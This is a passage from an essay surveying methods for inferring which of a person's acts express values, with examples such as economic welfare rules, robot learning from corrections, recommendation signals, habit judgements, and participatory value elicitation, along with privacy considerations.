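They prove that the rule never ranks options in a circle, with a better than b, b better than c, and c better than a, provided that it covers choices from every finite set of options. They also prove that any other rule that never overrides a person's own choices draws fewer distinctions.

A habit that someone never breaks passes this test. If a woman brushes her teeth on 30 nights out of 30, she has never skipped brushing when she could have brushed, so under the rule brushing is better for her. If she skips it once after a late flight, the rule no longer ranks brushing above skipping, unless the economist treats brushing while exhausted as a different option from brushing on an ordinary night. Bernheim and Rangel leave such decisions to whoever applies the rule. The rule discounts inconsistent behaviour rather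 than value-neutral behaviour, and an unthinking routine can be more consistent than a choice that someone agonises over.

### Deleting suspect choices

Bernheim and Rangel also allow an economist to delete some choices before applying the rule, if evidence from outside the choices suggests that the person misunderstood the options. In one of their examples, a man chooses one thing when someone describes the options aloud, and another when part of the description is in writing. If the room was dark, or he is blind, the first choice is the better guide to what he wants. They also mention American visitors to Britain who look only to the left and step in front of a car, which isn't evidence that they wanted to be hit.

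In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argued that sights and places a person associates with a drug disrupt the brain's forecasts of reward. They would therefore discount the choices an addict makes around those cues and rely on choices made elsewhere. For Frankfurt's unwilling addict, this would mean discounting his drug use and treating the steps he takes to avoid it as evidence of what he values.

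Habitual choices might be deleted too. Bernheim and Rangel count a choice as suspect if the person considered only a few of the available options, which seems to describe a woman who brushes her teeth every night and never thinks of going to bed without doing so. But deleting every such night would leave no choices about brushing. For people whose choices are nearly all suspect, such as those with severe dementia, Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people who can decide for themselves. Doing this for the woman would show an observer what people like her value, but the observer wanted to learn what she values herself.

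She also cannot settle the matter by choosing which of her choices to trust. Bernheim and Rangel point out that this would itself be a choice, and it might conflict with a further choice about whether to trust it.

In *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016), Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden object to the whole practice of removing errors to find what people really prefer. They think it treats a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts the agent's consistent preferences, and they see no good reason to believe this inner agent exists. For example, a diner might take cake when it is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is there. Even if he reasoned perfectly, his appetite could still change with the display, and an economist would then have no mistake to correct.

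Bernheim and Rangel's basic rule survives this objection fairly well because it leaves cake and fruit unranked, so it doesn't require the diner to have a hidden preference between them. According to *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, the approach's main attraction is that it works directly from choices and needs no "potentially unverifiable assumptions" about the aims behind them.

The objection is stronger against discounting some choices than others. The visitor who looked the wrong way plainly didn't see the car. But an economist who claims that an addict misjudges how rewarding the drug will be needs to know the right judgement, and can't learn it from the addict's choices.

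### Acts that no known goal explains

A robot can also discount behaviour that none of the goals its designers gave it would explain. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea to a robot arm that carries cups from a shelf to a table. People teach the arm by guiding it through the movement or by pushing it while it works.

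The designers list features that a person might care about, such as smooth movement, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. A candidate objective is a set of weights on these features that gives each movement a cost. The robot then uses the same formula for choices as inverse reinforcement learning, with low cost in place of high reward.

β measures how reliably people pick better options. Designers usually fix it in advance, but Bobu and colleagues had the robot estimate it together with the weights. If some set of weights explains a demonstration well, the estimated β is high and the robot learns a lot. If β is near zero for every set of weights, all of them explain the demonstration equally badly, and the robot's estimates don't change.

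In one test, the robot found the right weights with high confidence from a simulated demonstration that kept the cup as close to the table as possible. It found the same weights with less confidence when a real person gave a less tidy version of the demonstration. Another simulated demonstration kept the cup away from the person's body, but distance from the body was not among the listed features. The robot's estimates then spread almost evenly over every possible set of weights, at the lowest levels of confidence.

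Pushes need a faster calculation, because the arm has to respond while it is moving. The robot compares the actual push, u, with the gentlest push that would have changed the listed features by the same amount, u*:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

Here k is the number of dimensions in which a push can vary, and λ reflects how much people dislike effort. If someone pushes with a force of 5 when 4 would have been enough, the difference between the squares is 9. If 1 would have been enough, the difference is 24, so the robot's confidence is less than half as high. The robot then adjusts its weights in proportion to the probability that its features can explain the push.

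Bobu and colleagues illustrate the benefit of estimating β with a robot whose model of human preferences includes only closeness to the table. A person keeps turning the robot's hand to hold a coffee mug upright. With a fixed β, the robot wrongly changes the weight it gives to closeness to the table, and its movements start to waver. With an estimated β, the weight changes very little.

The person with the mug cares about not spilling the coffee, so her pushes are value-laden in the motivational sense. The robot's confidence is low because its list has a gap. Bobu and colleagues interpret low confidence this way, and suggest that a robot could stop and ask for clarification or, in some settings, dismiss the push and carry on. Dismissing the push keeps the robot from learning something false, but it also discards the only sign that the list is incomplete.

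An observer who took low confidence as a sign of value-neutral behaviour would make serious mistakes. Suppose household software has only health, comfort and thrift on its list of values, and it records a man washing before he prays. None of the three explains why he washes in a fixed order, so the software's confidence would be low, even though the washing may matter to him more than almost anything else he does that day. Maria brushes her teeth absent-mindedly, but the software's confidence would be high because a concern for health predicts that she will brush them every night.

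Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that as more goals are added to the list, one goal will often fit an act roughly, and the robot will misclassify the remaining mismatch as ordinary clumsiness. They think only more varied input from the person can reveal the error. Their tests involved arm movements and a handful of features, so the method may work less well with the range of things people care about at home.

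### Measuring other acts against a trusted signal

Recommendation software has the opposite problem to the robot's, because it records enormous numbers of small acts that mean little individually. People may click on or reply to a post because it makes them angry. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) looked for one act whose meaning they trusted and used it to work out how much the others indicate about what users value. They studied notifications on Twitter, now called X, and by "value" they mean only that a user values a particular notification, which is much narrower than valuing honesty or freedom.

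They trusted one act, pressing "See less often", and assumed that nobody who presses this button values the notification. Roughly, other acts that are common among notifications people reject this way are weaker evidence of value than acts that are rare among them.

To turn this into probabilities, Milli and colleagues needed a diagram of how the acts depend on one another, since a user has to open a notification before replying to it. They also assumed that pressing the button is equally good evidence however the user came to press it. They then compared notifications Twitter had sent at random with ones an algorithm had chosen, and assumed users valued none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones.

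The table gives some results from three days of data. Before observing any act, the researchers set a probability of 0.5 that a user values a notification. The last column comes from a version of the diagram in which opening or clicking on a notification does not affect whether users press "See less often".

| What the user did | Probability that the user values the notification | Probability without the link to "See less often" |
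|---|---|---|
| Clicked on it in the app | 0.65 | 0.32 |
| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| Stayed on the post for more than 6 seconds | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| Replied | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Marked the post as a favourite | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Retweeted it | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Without the link, most acts seemed to show that people did not value a notification. Milli and colleagues realised that users often look at a post before deciding they want fewer like it. These users clicked to find out what the post contained, but the calculation had treated their clicks as signs of dislike.

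The researchers spotted the problem because the numbers looked wrong. They expected every act except opting out of notifications to raise the probability of value, and they kept the diagram that produced this result. Their expectation is sensible, but it did not come from the data, and the final estimates can't count as independent evidence for it. Milli and colleagues suggest comparing such estimates with users' survey answers, which would be a better test.

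The method also depends on picking the right signal. Milli and colleagues note that some people mark a post as a favourite to bookmark it or to end a conversation, so a favourite is not always a sign of value. The "See less often" button has fewer other uses, but someone who enjoys celebrity gossip and is ashamed of it might press it on exactly the posts she finds hardest to resist. Watson would say that she wants the gossip without valuing it, and a company that equates value with enjoyment would misunderstand her.

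A home assistant could treat "stop reminding me about this" in the same way, and learn which routines people would happily drop. But people seldom comment on routines that run smoothly. The estimates also average over millions of users, so a reply from someone who answers everything counts as much as one from someone who replies once a year. Maria's brushing would likewise get the same weight as Ruth's.

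### How people discount one another's habits

*Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people judging someone they know take that person's history into account. In the first experiment, 264 adults saw a map on which a commuter took the shortest route home, either twice or eight times. Then a shortcut opened. Most participants expected the commuter to use it, though slightly fewer did after eight trips (86%) than after two (94%).

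The researchers then told participants that the commuter had kept to the old route, and asked why. After two trips, 43% of participants mentioned habit or something like it, and 57% did after eight.

In a follow-up, another group read that the commuter, Bob, might miss the shortcut out of habit. They thought this more likely the longer he had been commuting, but even after 20 days they put the probability below one half. When the instructions did not mention habit, the number of days made no significant difference. People evidently know that repetition forms habits, but they may not think of this unless reminded. They may also underestimate how much habit affects behaviour. Gershman and colleagues cite research in which most people who had been through a virtual maze nine times then overlooked half of the shortcuts that opened.

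Participants thought of habit more readily in a story about a door. A man starting a new job learns that his office door will jam if he turns the knob anticlockwise. He turns it anticlockwise anyway, and a colleague is stuck inside all day. When the man's doors at home opened anticlockwise, 32 of 41 participants attributed his action to habit, whereas 27 of the 41 called it an accident when his doors at home opened clockwise. Participants in another group blamed him less when he had the habit (48 on a scale from 0 to 100) than when he didn't (69).

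Haste also affected predictions. In a further experiment, participants predicted which way a man used to anticlockwise knobs would turn this one, on a scale from 0 (definitely anticlockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average was 33 if he was rushing to a meeting and 64 if he had plenty of time and hesitated first. Whether he hesitated made no difference to how much people blamed him once he had jammed the door.

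These observers judge habit by what the person has practised and how quickly he acts, which are better clues than those in the formulas. But the habit is easy to see in the door story because everyone assumes that the man wants to get into his office, so a turn in the wrong direction needs another explanation. When Maria brushes her teeth out of habit, she does exactly what she would do out of concern for her health, so nothing about the act prompts an observer to look for another explanation.

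Participants excused the man partly because they did not think he wanted to trap his colleague, so an observer should not infer malice from the jammed door. Habits may still reflect values, though. Gershman and colleagues give the example of someone who, without much thought, offers a seat to people who need it.

### Values and the features that accompany them

Even when an act clearly reflects a value, an observer can attribute it to the wrong feature of the situation. Suppose a patient always chooses doctors who take time to explain treatments, and all of them happen to be family doctors. An assistant might conclude that she wants family doctors and steer her away from a specialist who explains things well.

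*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests which conclusion language models draw. The researchers first show a model 5, 20 or 40 choices by an invented user. In one set, the user always picks software that avoids harming people and adapts to its users over software that corrects past errors and behaves the same for everyone. The researchers then swap the features and ask the model to predict whether the user would pick a program that avoids harm but behaves the same for everyone, or one that corrects past errors but adapts to its users.

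The score is the share of predictions that follow the value (here, avoiding harm) rather than the surface feature. Random guessing would score 0.5. The values are six moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross and five of Schwartz's values.

Nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta averaged 0.30, ranging from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 mini to 0.40 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Showing them 40 choices instead of 5 made almost no difference. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the average to 0.25, and explicitly telling them to follow the deeper value raised it only to 0.33. They did best when the user's value was tradition, at 0.51. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

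A low score doesn't necessarily mean a model reasoned badly. The value and the surface feature predict the user's past choices equally well, so the examples give no reason to prefer either. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value is not always reasonable, and describe their test as a worst case. The results with explicit instructions are more worrying, because the models were told what the researchers wanted and still usually followed the surface feature.

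The study doesn't show that people would do better. Human participants predicted the user's choice correctly in 91% of cases, but the researchers had told them which value the user preferred and had not swapped the features. The language models also did well at identifying the options once told the values. They seem to struggle mainly to infer the value behind a series of choices.

The benchmark also relies on a prior decision about what counts as a value. The researchers asked crowdworkers to rate whether each preference was deep or shallow. When neutral answers were excluded, the ratings matched the researchers' own classification 70% of the time, and 90% for the surface features that made the final list. The researchers also considered a preference for formal or informal address. A grandmother who dislikes software using her first name might see that as a matter of respect. If so, a model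 that predicted her choices from the form of address would have detected something she values.

### What each rule takes for granted

All of these approaches require an observer to assume something about what people value, or about which behaviour shows it, before looking at the behaviour in question.

| Approach | What counts for less | What the observer assumes beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Bernheim and Rangel | Choices that conflict, or that rest on a misunderstanding | The remaining choices show what is better for the person |
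| Bobu and colleagues | Pushes that no candidate objective explains | The list covers the things the person might care about |
| Milli and colleagues | Acts that often accompany rejection | Pressing one button always means the same thing |
| Participants in Gershman and colleagues | Acts that fit a habit better than a goal | The person has the ordinary goal, such as getting through a door |
| Ashkinaze and colleagues | Surface features of the chosen option | Everyone draws the line between values and surface features in the same place |

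Bernheim and Rangel assume the least about what people value, since they need no list of values or goals, but as a result they treat an unbroken habit as a clear preference. Milli and colleagues make a stronger assumption that is easier to check, because a researcher can ask people why they pressed the button. That seems a better trade-off for anyone who can reach the people concerned. Every approach needs some assumptions of this kind, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that behaviour alone can't separate what people want from how they act on it.

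The approaches also differ in whether they discard behaviour or reduce its weight. Discarding usually wastes information. On Twitter, a filter that kept only acts implying at least a 0.7 probability that the user values the content would drop every click, even though a click raises that probability from 0.5 to 0.65. Graded weights can also vary with circumstances. Milli and colleagues found that spending a long time in the app was strong evidence of value if the user had opened the notification from the home screen (0.91), but weaker evidence if the user had clicked on it while already in the app (0.64).

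A filter that keeps only acts that were probably real choices can discard useful evidence. Suppose a man phones his mother every Sunday, and an observer thinks he makes a real choice on 20% of Sundays and otherwise acts from habit, which leads to a call 95% of the time. When he chooses, he calls with probability 0.9 if he is attached to her and 0.3 if he isn't. The filter would discard every call. If the observer instead gives each call partial weight, each is about 1.15 times as likely if he is attached, and a year of calls favours attachment by about 1,200 to 1. A missed Sunday would count against attachment by 3 to 1, and the filter would ignore that too.

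But the result depends heavily on the figure of 20%. If he chooses on only 2% of Sundays, the same 52 calls favour attachment by less than 2 to 1. As with the nights of toothbrushing, an observer can't tell from an unbroken record which figure is right. Bernheim and Rangel suggest checking whether a conclusion changes when doubtful choices are included or left out, and an observer could likewise try a range of weights. Here the conclusion would change a great deal, so it would be sensible to ask the man what he would do if his mother said she would be busy on Sundays from now on.

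## Learning the boundary with the people concerned

A man who phones his mother on Sundays could say what he would do if she were busy, which no record of his calls can show. Some researchers have asked trained readers to look for values in what others wrote, while others have interviewed people about their own values. Nobody seems to have built a system that learns from people which of their own acts are value-laden, but several of the parts it would need exist.

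### Finding the values in a debate

Axies is a method for listing the values that matter in a particular debate. Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2022) tested it in *What Values should an Agent Align with?* on opinions from the two Dutch surveys, about 59,000 on lifting COVID-19 restrictions and 3,200 on energy policy. They expected residents to find it easier to choose between energy independence and protecting the landscape than between "self-direction" and "security", two of Schwartz's general values.

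Annotators first work alone. Software turns each opinion into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then shows the annotator the opinion that differs most from those the group has seen and from the values the annotator has recorded. The annotator can add a value, revise one on the list, or move on. Annotators stop when several new opinions in a row lead to no changes. In the experiments, this took a little over an hour and produced an average of 11 values for the pandemic and 13 for energy.

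Three annotators then merge their lists, starting with the two values the software rates as most similar. Merging took another 105 to 120 minutes. For the pandemic, both groups' lists included autonomy, but one also had economic prosperity and care, while the other had economic security and belonging to a group.

Eighty people took part in the experiments. Six researchers made the lists, and two graduate students with a background in policy judged how useful each value would be to a policymaker. The other 72, recruited online, rated how clear the values were and used them to label opinions. The students, who did not know which list each value came from, rated the values from Axies well above Schwartz's for the debate in question. An earlier version of the study, which Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues (2021) published as *Axies*, had 60 participants and did not make this comparison.

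Some opinions contain no useful information about values. The researchers deleted those that contained only punctuation or words such as "the" and "and", and the online workers could mark an opinion as "not value-laden". But the annotators who made the lists moved on both from uninformative opinions and from those that repeated a value they already had. That is fine for making a list, which needs each value only once, but a system that had to learn which opinions are value-laden would need the two cases to be recorded separately.

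The software may also bring up irrelevant remarks early, because they differ from everything else. Liscio et al., in *Identifying Context-Specific Values via Hybrid Intelligence*, suggest comparing Axies with a fully manual version to see how much the software helps. Another test would be to show the finished lists to the citizens who wrote the opinions.

### Ranking values from points and reasons

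A list of values doesn't show how any one person ranks them. Siebert, Liscio and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*, tried to infer these rankings from the energy survey that the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân ran in 2020. Its 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 of them gave a total of 3,229 explanations for their choices. Four annotators found 18 values in the explanations, and the researchers kept the five most common.

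The method starts with a table showing which values are relevant to which policies. A value counts as relevant to a policy if at least 20 explanations of support for that policy expressed it. The researchers score a value for each participant by adding up the points that person gave to the policies it is relevant to.

Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, illustrate this with a participant who divides 100 points among six options: 10 for having the municipality take the lead, 20 for leaving things to residents, 30 for leaving them to the market, 20 for large-scale generation in a few places, 0 for energy storage and 20 for becoming a major energy supplier. Suppose she explains her support for the market by saying that somebody has to take charge, so leadership is the only value in her explanation.

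| Value | Score from points alone | Score after her explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-effectiveness | 100 | 70 |
| Cooperation | 80 | 50 |
| Nature and landscape | 70 | 70 |
| Leadership | 60 | 60 |
| Self-determination | 30 | 30 |

Her points put leadership fourth, but it is the value she mentioned in her explanation. When points and explanations conflict, the method follows the explanation. It therefore assumes that the values ranked above leadership had nothing to do with her support for the market, and takes those 30 points away from cost-effectiveness and cooperation. Nature and landscape loses nothing, because the table did not link it to the market. Leadership rises to third place.

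Other versions of the method use explanations only to break ties, or compare one person's explanations for different policies. The researchers also tried combining all three.

Siebert and colleagues base the rule on Scheffler's account of valuing. Their example is Alice, who cares about online privacy but posts a photograph of her conference talk because she wants recognition. The post alone might suggest that privacy means little to her. She probably does value it if she brings it up when her friends discuss sharing pictures, and probably doesn't if it never affects her thinking about what to do.

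To test the rankings, Liscio and colleagues asked two evaluators to read participants' choices and explanations and say which of two values mattered more to each person. In 281 of their 1,047 judgements, the evaluators said they could not tell. Both gave an answer on 269 comparisons, but they agreed on only 122 of them (45%, kappa 0.247). On those 122, the combined method matched the evaluators 2.64 times as well as points alone did.

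This supports using explanations, but the comparison favoured them. Cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six policies, so the method using points alone gave it 100 for every participant and always ranked it first. Explanations alone did almost as well as the combined method. The evaluators had also read the explanations, which gave an advantage to any method that used them. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge that it would have been better to ask the participants.

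The method also allows an explanation to have no value label, since not every explanation has to express a value. But an unlabelled explanation might express one of the 13 values that the researchers dropped. As with the robot whose list of goals was too short, behaviour that expresses a value missing from the list can look value-neutral.

### Choosing whom to ask

When a person's points and explanations conflict, the software may have misread the explanation, or the person may have chosen one thing and argued for another. Siebert and colleagues imagine an assistant that checks by asking questions such as "Privacy is more important than social recognition to you. Is that correct?" A municipality can't ask everyone, so Liscio and colleagues tested starting with the people whose two rankings differed most.

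They simulated this, using the annotators' existing labels in place of participants' answers. They trained a language model to label the values in explanations, starting with explanations from 10% of the participants available for training and adding the labels for 39 more participants at each step. They compared their rule with picking participants at random and with picking the explanations for which the model's predictions were least certain.

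The rule made no significant difference to how well the model labelled explanations or to the rankings. With all three ways of choosing, the model came close to its best performance after seeing about 30% of the explanations. Liscio and colleagues suggest that the rankings improved mainly because the model had more labels, whoever they came from. They also suspect that the gap between the two rankings is a poor sign of whose answers would be informative.

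The way they measured the gap supports this suspicion. Each pair of values adds 2 to the gap if the rankings put the pair in opposite orders, and 1 if only one of the rankings has a tie. Five values make ten pairs, so the largest possible gap is 20. If someone's explanations mention none of the five values, every pair is tied in that ranking, which puts it 10 away from any ranking without ties. The gap is only 8 for someone whose explanations contradict her points on four pairs and agree on the other six. The rule would therefore select the person who mentioned no values first. Liscio and colleagues found that it tended to select people who had written fewer explanations than average.

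### Values cards

A conversation can separate values from other motives more directly. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had a chatbot interview 500 Americans about how an AI system should answer difficult requests, such as one for advice about an abortion. The interviews produced "values cards", each with a title, a short summary and a list of what the person pays attention to when choosing.

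The researchers follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria that people use in choosing and that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with a close friend might look for one that is open and is quiet enough for an intimate talk. Both criteria affect the choice, but only the wish for intimacy concerns something the person cherishes.

The chatbot asks what people attended to in choices they have made, and the method keeps only the criteria they regard as part of living well. If someone offers a political slogan, the chatbot asks about a personal choice to find out what lies behind the slogan. The cards can also separate values that share a name. For example, one person who values honesty may attend to how strong the evidence is, and another to whether a remark could mislead.

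Applied to toothbrushing, the method would probably drop Tom's interest in avoiding the drill, unless he saw avoiding pain as part of living well. It would keep Ruth's concern for her body. Klingefjord and colleagues admit that the distinction between instrumental and other criteria is rather vague, and people may need help to apply it. For example, someone who says he wants to be on time could want this because lateness costs him money or because it shows disrespect.

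Most participants (89.1%) felt that the process represented them well. This is good evidence that people accept the cards, though they might also accept a flattering description that was wrong. Participants also said they came away with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. This is a benefit, but it makes it hard to tell whether the interview revealed values they already had or helped to form them.

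The interviews are about choices where people see something important at stake, so they would rarely cover behaviour like Maria's. A method for everyday life would have to start with acts that may not express any value.

### A procedure for learning one person's boundary

These methods suggest how a system could learn the boundary. The procedure below combines existing parts, and no experiment has tested it as a whole.

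1. Ask the person what moved them on a particular occasion.
2. Keep each person's answer instead of taking a majority vote.
3. Predict how likely this person is to call this act value-laden in this situation.
4. Ask again where the answer would most change the inferred ranking of values.
5. Let the person correct the result.

*Inferring Values via Hybrid Intelligence* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) proposes that software help people reflect by asking what motivated a specific choice. The question should not mention a value, because people readily agree to one that somebody else brings up. The system must accept both "Nothing in particular" and "I don't know" as answers, and should store them separately.

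If the system asked only about motives, it would miss the values behind habits such as the morning runs of the man whose father had a heart attack. It should also ask whether he would mind giving up running, and why. It should record his answers to both questions, because a run can serve something he values even on a day when he isn't thinking about it.

Keeping individual answers matters because a majority vote would discard the answers of people who differ. Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues (2025), in *Taking a SEAT*, asked five computer science students to label the values in 50 explanations from the energy survey. They agreed barely more than they would have by chance (kappa = 0.0144). A majority label for such data would describe the views of very few people, if any.

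But a system can't ask everyone about everything, so it has to combine what one person says with what others say. A simple way is to treat other people's answers as if they were a few answers of the person's own:

estimate = (k × p + y) / (k + n)

Here p is the share of other people's answers that call this kind of act value-laden, and k is the number of the person's own answers it counts as. The person has answered n times and said yes y times. In an invented example, 30% of other people's answers call bedtime toothbrushing value-laden, and the system counts this as four of the person's own answers, so p = 0.3 and k = 4.

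| Person | Own answers | Estimated chance of calling the act value-laden |
|---|---|---|
| Someone the system has not asked | None | 30% |
| Maria | No, three times | 17% |
| Tom | Yes once, no twice | 31% |
| Ruth | Yes, three times | 60% |

A majority vote would have classed toothbrushing as value-neutral for all of them, including Ruth. The more often a person answers, the less other people's opinions affect the estimate for that person. The system could then use that estimate as a graded weight when it infers the person's ranking of values.

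### What predicts an individual's answer

A better prediction would use more than a count of earlier answers. Age, gender and nationality are easy to collect, but Dobrinoiu and colleagues cite research in which demographic details about annotators did not significantly improve predictions of how they would label a text.

They also tested another kind of information, the students' labels for each explanation's sentiment, emotion, argument and topic (SEAT, the study's acronym). A language model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, then predicted which values each student would see. The researchers scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the model predicts values the student did not see or misses values the student did see.

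With no information about the student, the model averaged 0.217. Adding examples of the student's labels on only one of the four dimensions did not improve the average. Adding all four kinds of label for ten explanations raised it to about 0.35, and the model did better for every student. Fifteen explanations were no better than ten, perhaps because the additional ones were less similar to the text in question.

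The best score was 0.444, for a student who already knew more than the others about theories of value. Dobrinoiu and colleagues warn that people whose answers are easier to predict could get better service from such systems. An assistant might keep misunderstanding someone who thinks about values in an unusual way or has never had to put their values into words.

The study is small, and its students interpreted strangers' explanations, whereas the procedure concerns people's own acts. The ten explanations also included the one whose values the model was predicting, so a student had to label its sentiment, emotion, argument and topic before the model could make its prediction. It would be quicker to ask the student about the values directly. F1 also doesn't count correct predictions that a student saw no value, though these matter most for finding value-neutral behaviour.

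### Which question to ask next

Suppose an assistant ranks family slightly above work for the man who phones his mother, and would reverse the order if it stopped counting the calls. It estimates an 80% chance that he regards the calls as an expression of attachment, so asking him about them has a 20% chance of changing the ranking. The assistant is less certain about his toothbrushing, at 50%, but he has said so much else about his health that neither answer would change where health ranks. The procedure would therefore ask about the calls, whereas a rule that picked the most uncertain act would ask about the toothbrushing.

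This seems a better reason to ask than the gap between two rankings, because it concerns what the answer would change. But the rule that Liscio and colleagues tested also seemed sensible beforehand, and it did no better than choosing people at random. Any test of the procedure should include random questions for comparison.

The assistant should show the man its evidence along with its conclusion. He might accept that family comes first but say that the calls are only a routine. Or he might accept the calls as evidence but reject the ranking, in which case the assistant has probably missed something about his work. If he could only approve or reject the ranking, the assistant would not know which mistake it had made.

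Trusting his answers is still a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, but it is one that he can see and object to.

### When every "why?" leads to a value

Market researchers use an interview technique called laddering, which Thomas Reynolds and Jonathan Gutman described in 1988. The interviewer asks why a product feature matters to a customer, then why that reason matters, and so on until the answers reach a personal value. Laddering is useful for finding out how people connect a product with what they care about, but it is a poor way to find value-neutral behaviour because the questions are designed to end at a value.

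For example, an interviewer asks Maria why she brushed her teeth, and she says she likes a clean mouth. As the interviewer keeps asking why, she says that she doesn't want bad breath at work, then that she doesn't want her colleagues to avoid her, and finally that belonging matters to her. Each answer may be true. Together they show that brushing can serve something she values, but she may have thought of the connection only during the interview.

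The chatbot that makes values cards carries a similar risk, because its instructions are to keep asking until it can confidently describe a value. This suits a conversation about abortion, where people almost certainly have values to describe. In a conversation about toothbrushing, a chatbot with the same instructions might keep asking even if there was no value to find.

An interviewer could limit the problem by stopping at the first reason the person would have given at the time, and by noting how many questions it took to reach a value. The interviewer could also ask about an act that hardly anyone thinks expresses a value, such as putting on the left sock before the right. If the questions lead to a value as easily for the sock as for toothbrushing, the answers reflect the interview more than they reflect Maria. Hypothetical questions, such as whether Tom would still brush after taking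 the pill against tooth decay, are also harder to answer with a chain of respectable reasons.

People may also give the wrong reason, either because they don't know why they acted or because another reason sounds better. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that a value is hard to fake in detail, since only people who act on it learn what to pay attention to. Asking for detail may expose someone who is repeating a slogan, but it would work less well with a man who used to go to church out of conviction and now goes to please his wife, because he still knows how a believer would describe the service.

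How honestly people explain their behaviour depends a lot on who is asking. The man with the late train has little reason to mislead his own assistant about why he apologised, but a good reason to mislead his employer's software. Asking again a few weeks later would catch some careless answers, but someone with something to hide can give the same false answer twice.

### The cost of asking

Many people will not answer. In the energy survey, 500 of the 1,376 participants explained none of their choices, even though they had divided up their points. The procedure would fill such gaps with other people's answers, so the boundary used for people who don't answer would be based on those who do. If busy parents answer less often than retired people, an assistant may misjudge what parents value while appearing to have plenty of data.

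Even willing people have limited patience. Labelling ten explanations on four dimensions, as in the study by Dobrinoiu and colleagues, takes 40 judgements, and the predictions based on them were still often wrong. A household assistant could reasonably ask a question every few days, so it would have to reserve its questions for acts that affect its decisions and leave most of what people do in a day unclassified.

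Questions can also change the behaviour they are about. If an assistant asks Maria twice in one week why she brushes her teeth, she may start thinking about her health as she does it. Liscio and colleagues welcome such reflection because they believe people are often unaware of their value preferences. But if Maria's brushing becomes value-laden only after she is asked, her new answer is not evidence about why she brushed in earlier years. The system should date each answer and avoid applying it to earlier behaviour.

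### Consent and privacy

To ask about a particular occasion, a system needs evidence that it took place. For toothbrushing, this might come from a microphone in the bathroom or a sensor in the brush. The microphone would also record other members of the household and visitors, who may never have agreed to it.

The answers can be more sensitive than the recordings. A sensor might show only that a man washes at certain times of day. Once he explains that he is preparing to pray, the system holds a record of his religion, which an employer, an insurer or a government could misuse.

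Liscio, van der Meer and colleagues obtained informed consent from everyone in the Axies experiments, but their participants' task had a clear end. Consent to months of observation at home is harder to give, because nobody knows beforehand what the system will record or infer. *Inferring Values via Hybrid Intelligence* therefore calls for channels for stakeholders to express both consent and dissent. In a home, this could mean letting any member of the household switch off the sensors, declare a room or an activity off limits, or delete an inference along with the recordings it was based on.

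If Ruth refuses to discuss her bedtime routine, the system should mark it as unknown. Marking it as neutral would penalise her for keeping it private, since the assistant would then plan her evenings as though the routine did not matter to her.

A less intrusive system would observe nothing and let people choose which acts to report. They would probably report the ones they thought important, such as volunteering or voting, so the system would learn a lot about clearly value-laden behaviour but little about the boundary. Occasional optional prompts at random moments would cover more of daily life without continuous recording, though they would still miss whatever people preferred not to mention.

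### A personal line or a shared one

If an assistant works only for Ruth, her own answers should decide which of her acts count as value-laden. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* shows one way to separate such answers from other people's expectations. Participants chose the values relevant to a question from a list, added any that were missing and ranked them. They reported what they personally considered important separately from what they thought their community expected. Ruth could likewise say that brushing is a duty for her but that her neighbours see it as routine.

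Letting people choose the values is different from letting them decide which behaviour expresses a value. *Values in the Wild* had no fixed list and found 2,483 distinct human values, but its researchers alone decided to count only explicit statements. People who revealed their values through their requests but never stated them had no way to object.

A municipality also has to combine many people's answers. Suppose one resident says that 40 of her acts this month expressed her concern for nature, while her neighbour, who cares as much, mentions two. If the municipality adds up acts, her view of nature will count 20 times as much as his, only because she considers more of her acts value-laden. The energy survey avoided this by giving everyone the same 100 points. A system that learns from daily behaviour could infer one ranking for each resident and give each ranking equal weight.

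The residents would still need to use "value-laden" in the same sense, or their answers couldn't be compared. Whoever runs the system has to choose the definition, and should explain the choice and let residents challenge it. Each resident would then decide how the definition applied to their own acts.

People have less authority over what their acts do to others. A father may say that his shouting at breakfast is a bad habit and expresses nothing he values. His statement is evidence about him, which the rest of his behaviour may support or count against. His children may say that the shouting spoils something they care about, and he can't overrule them by calling it a habit. A system that serves the whole family would have to record both accounts.
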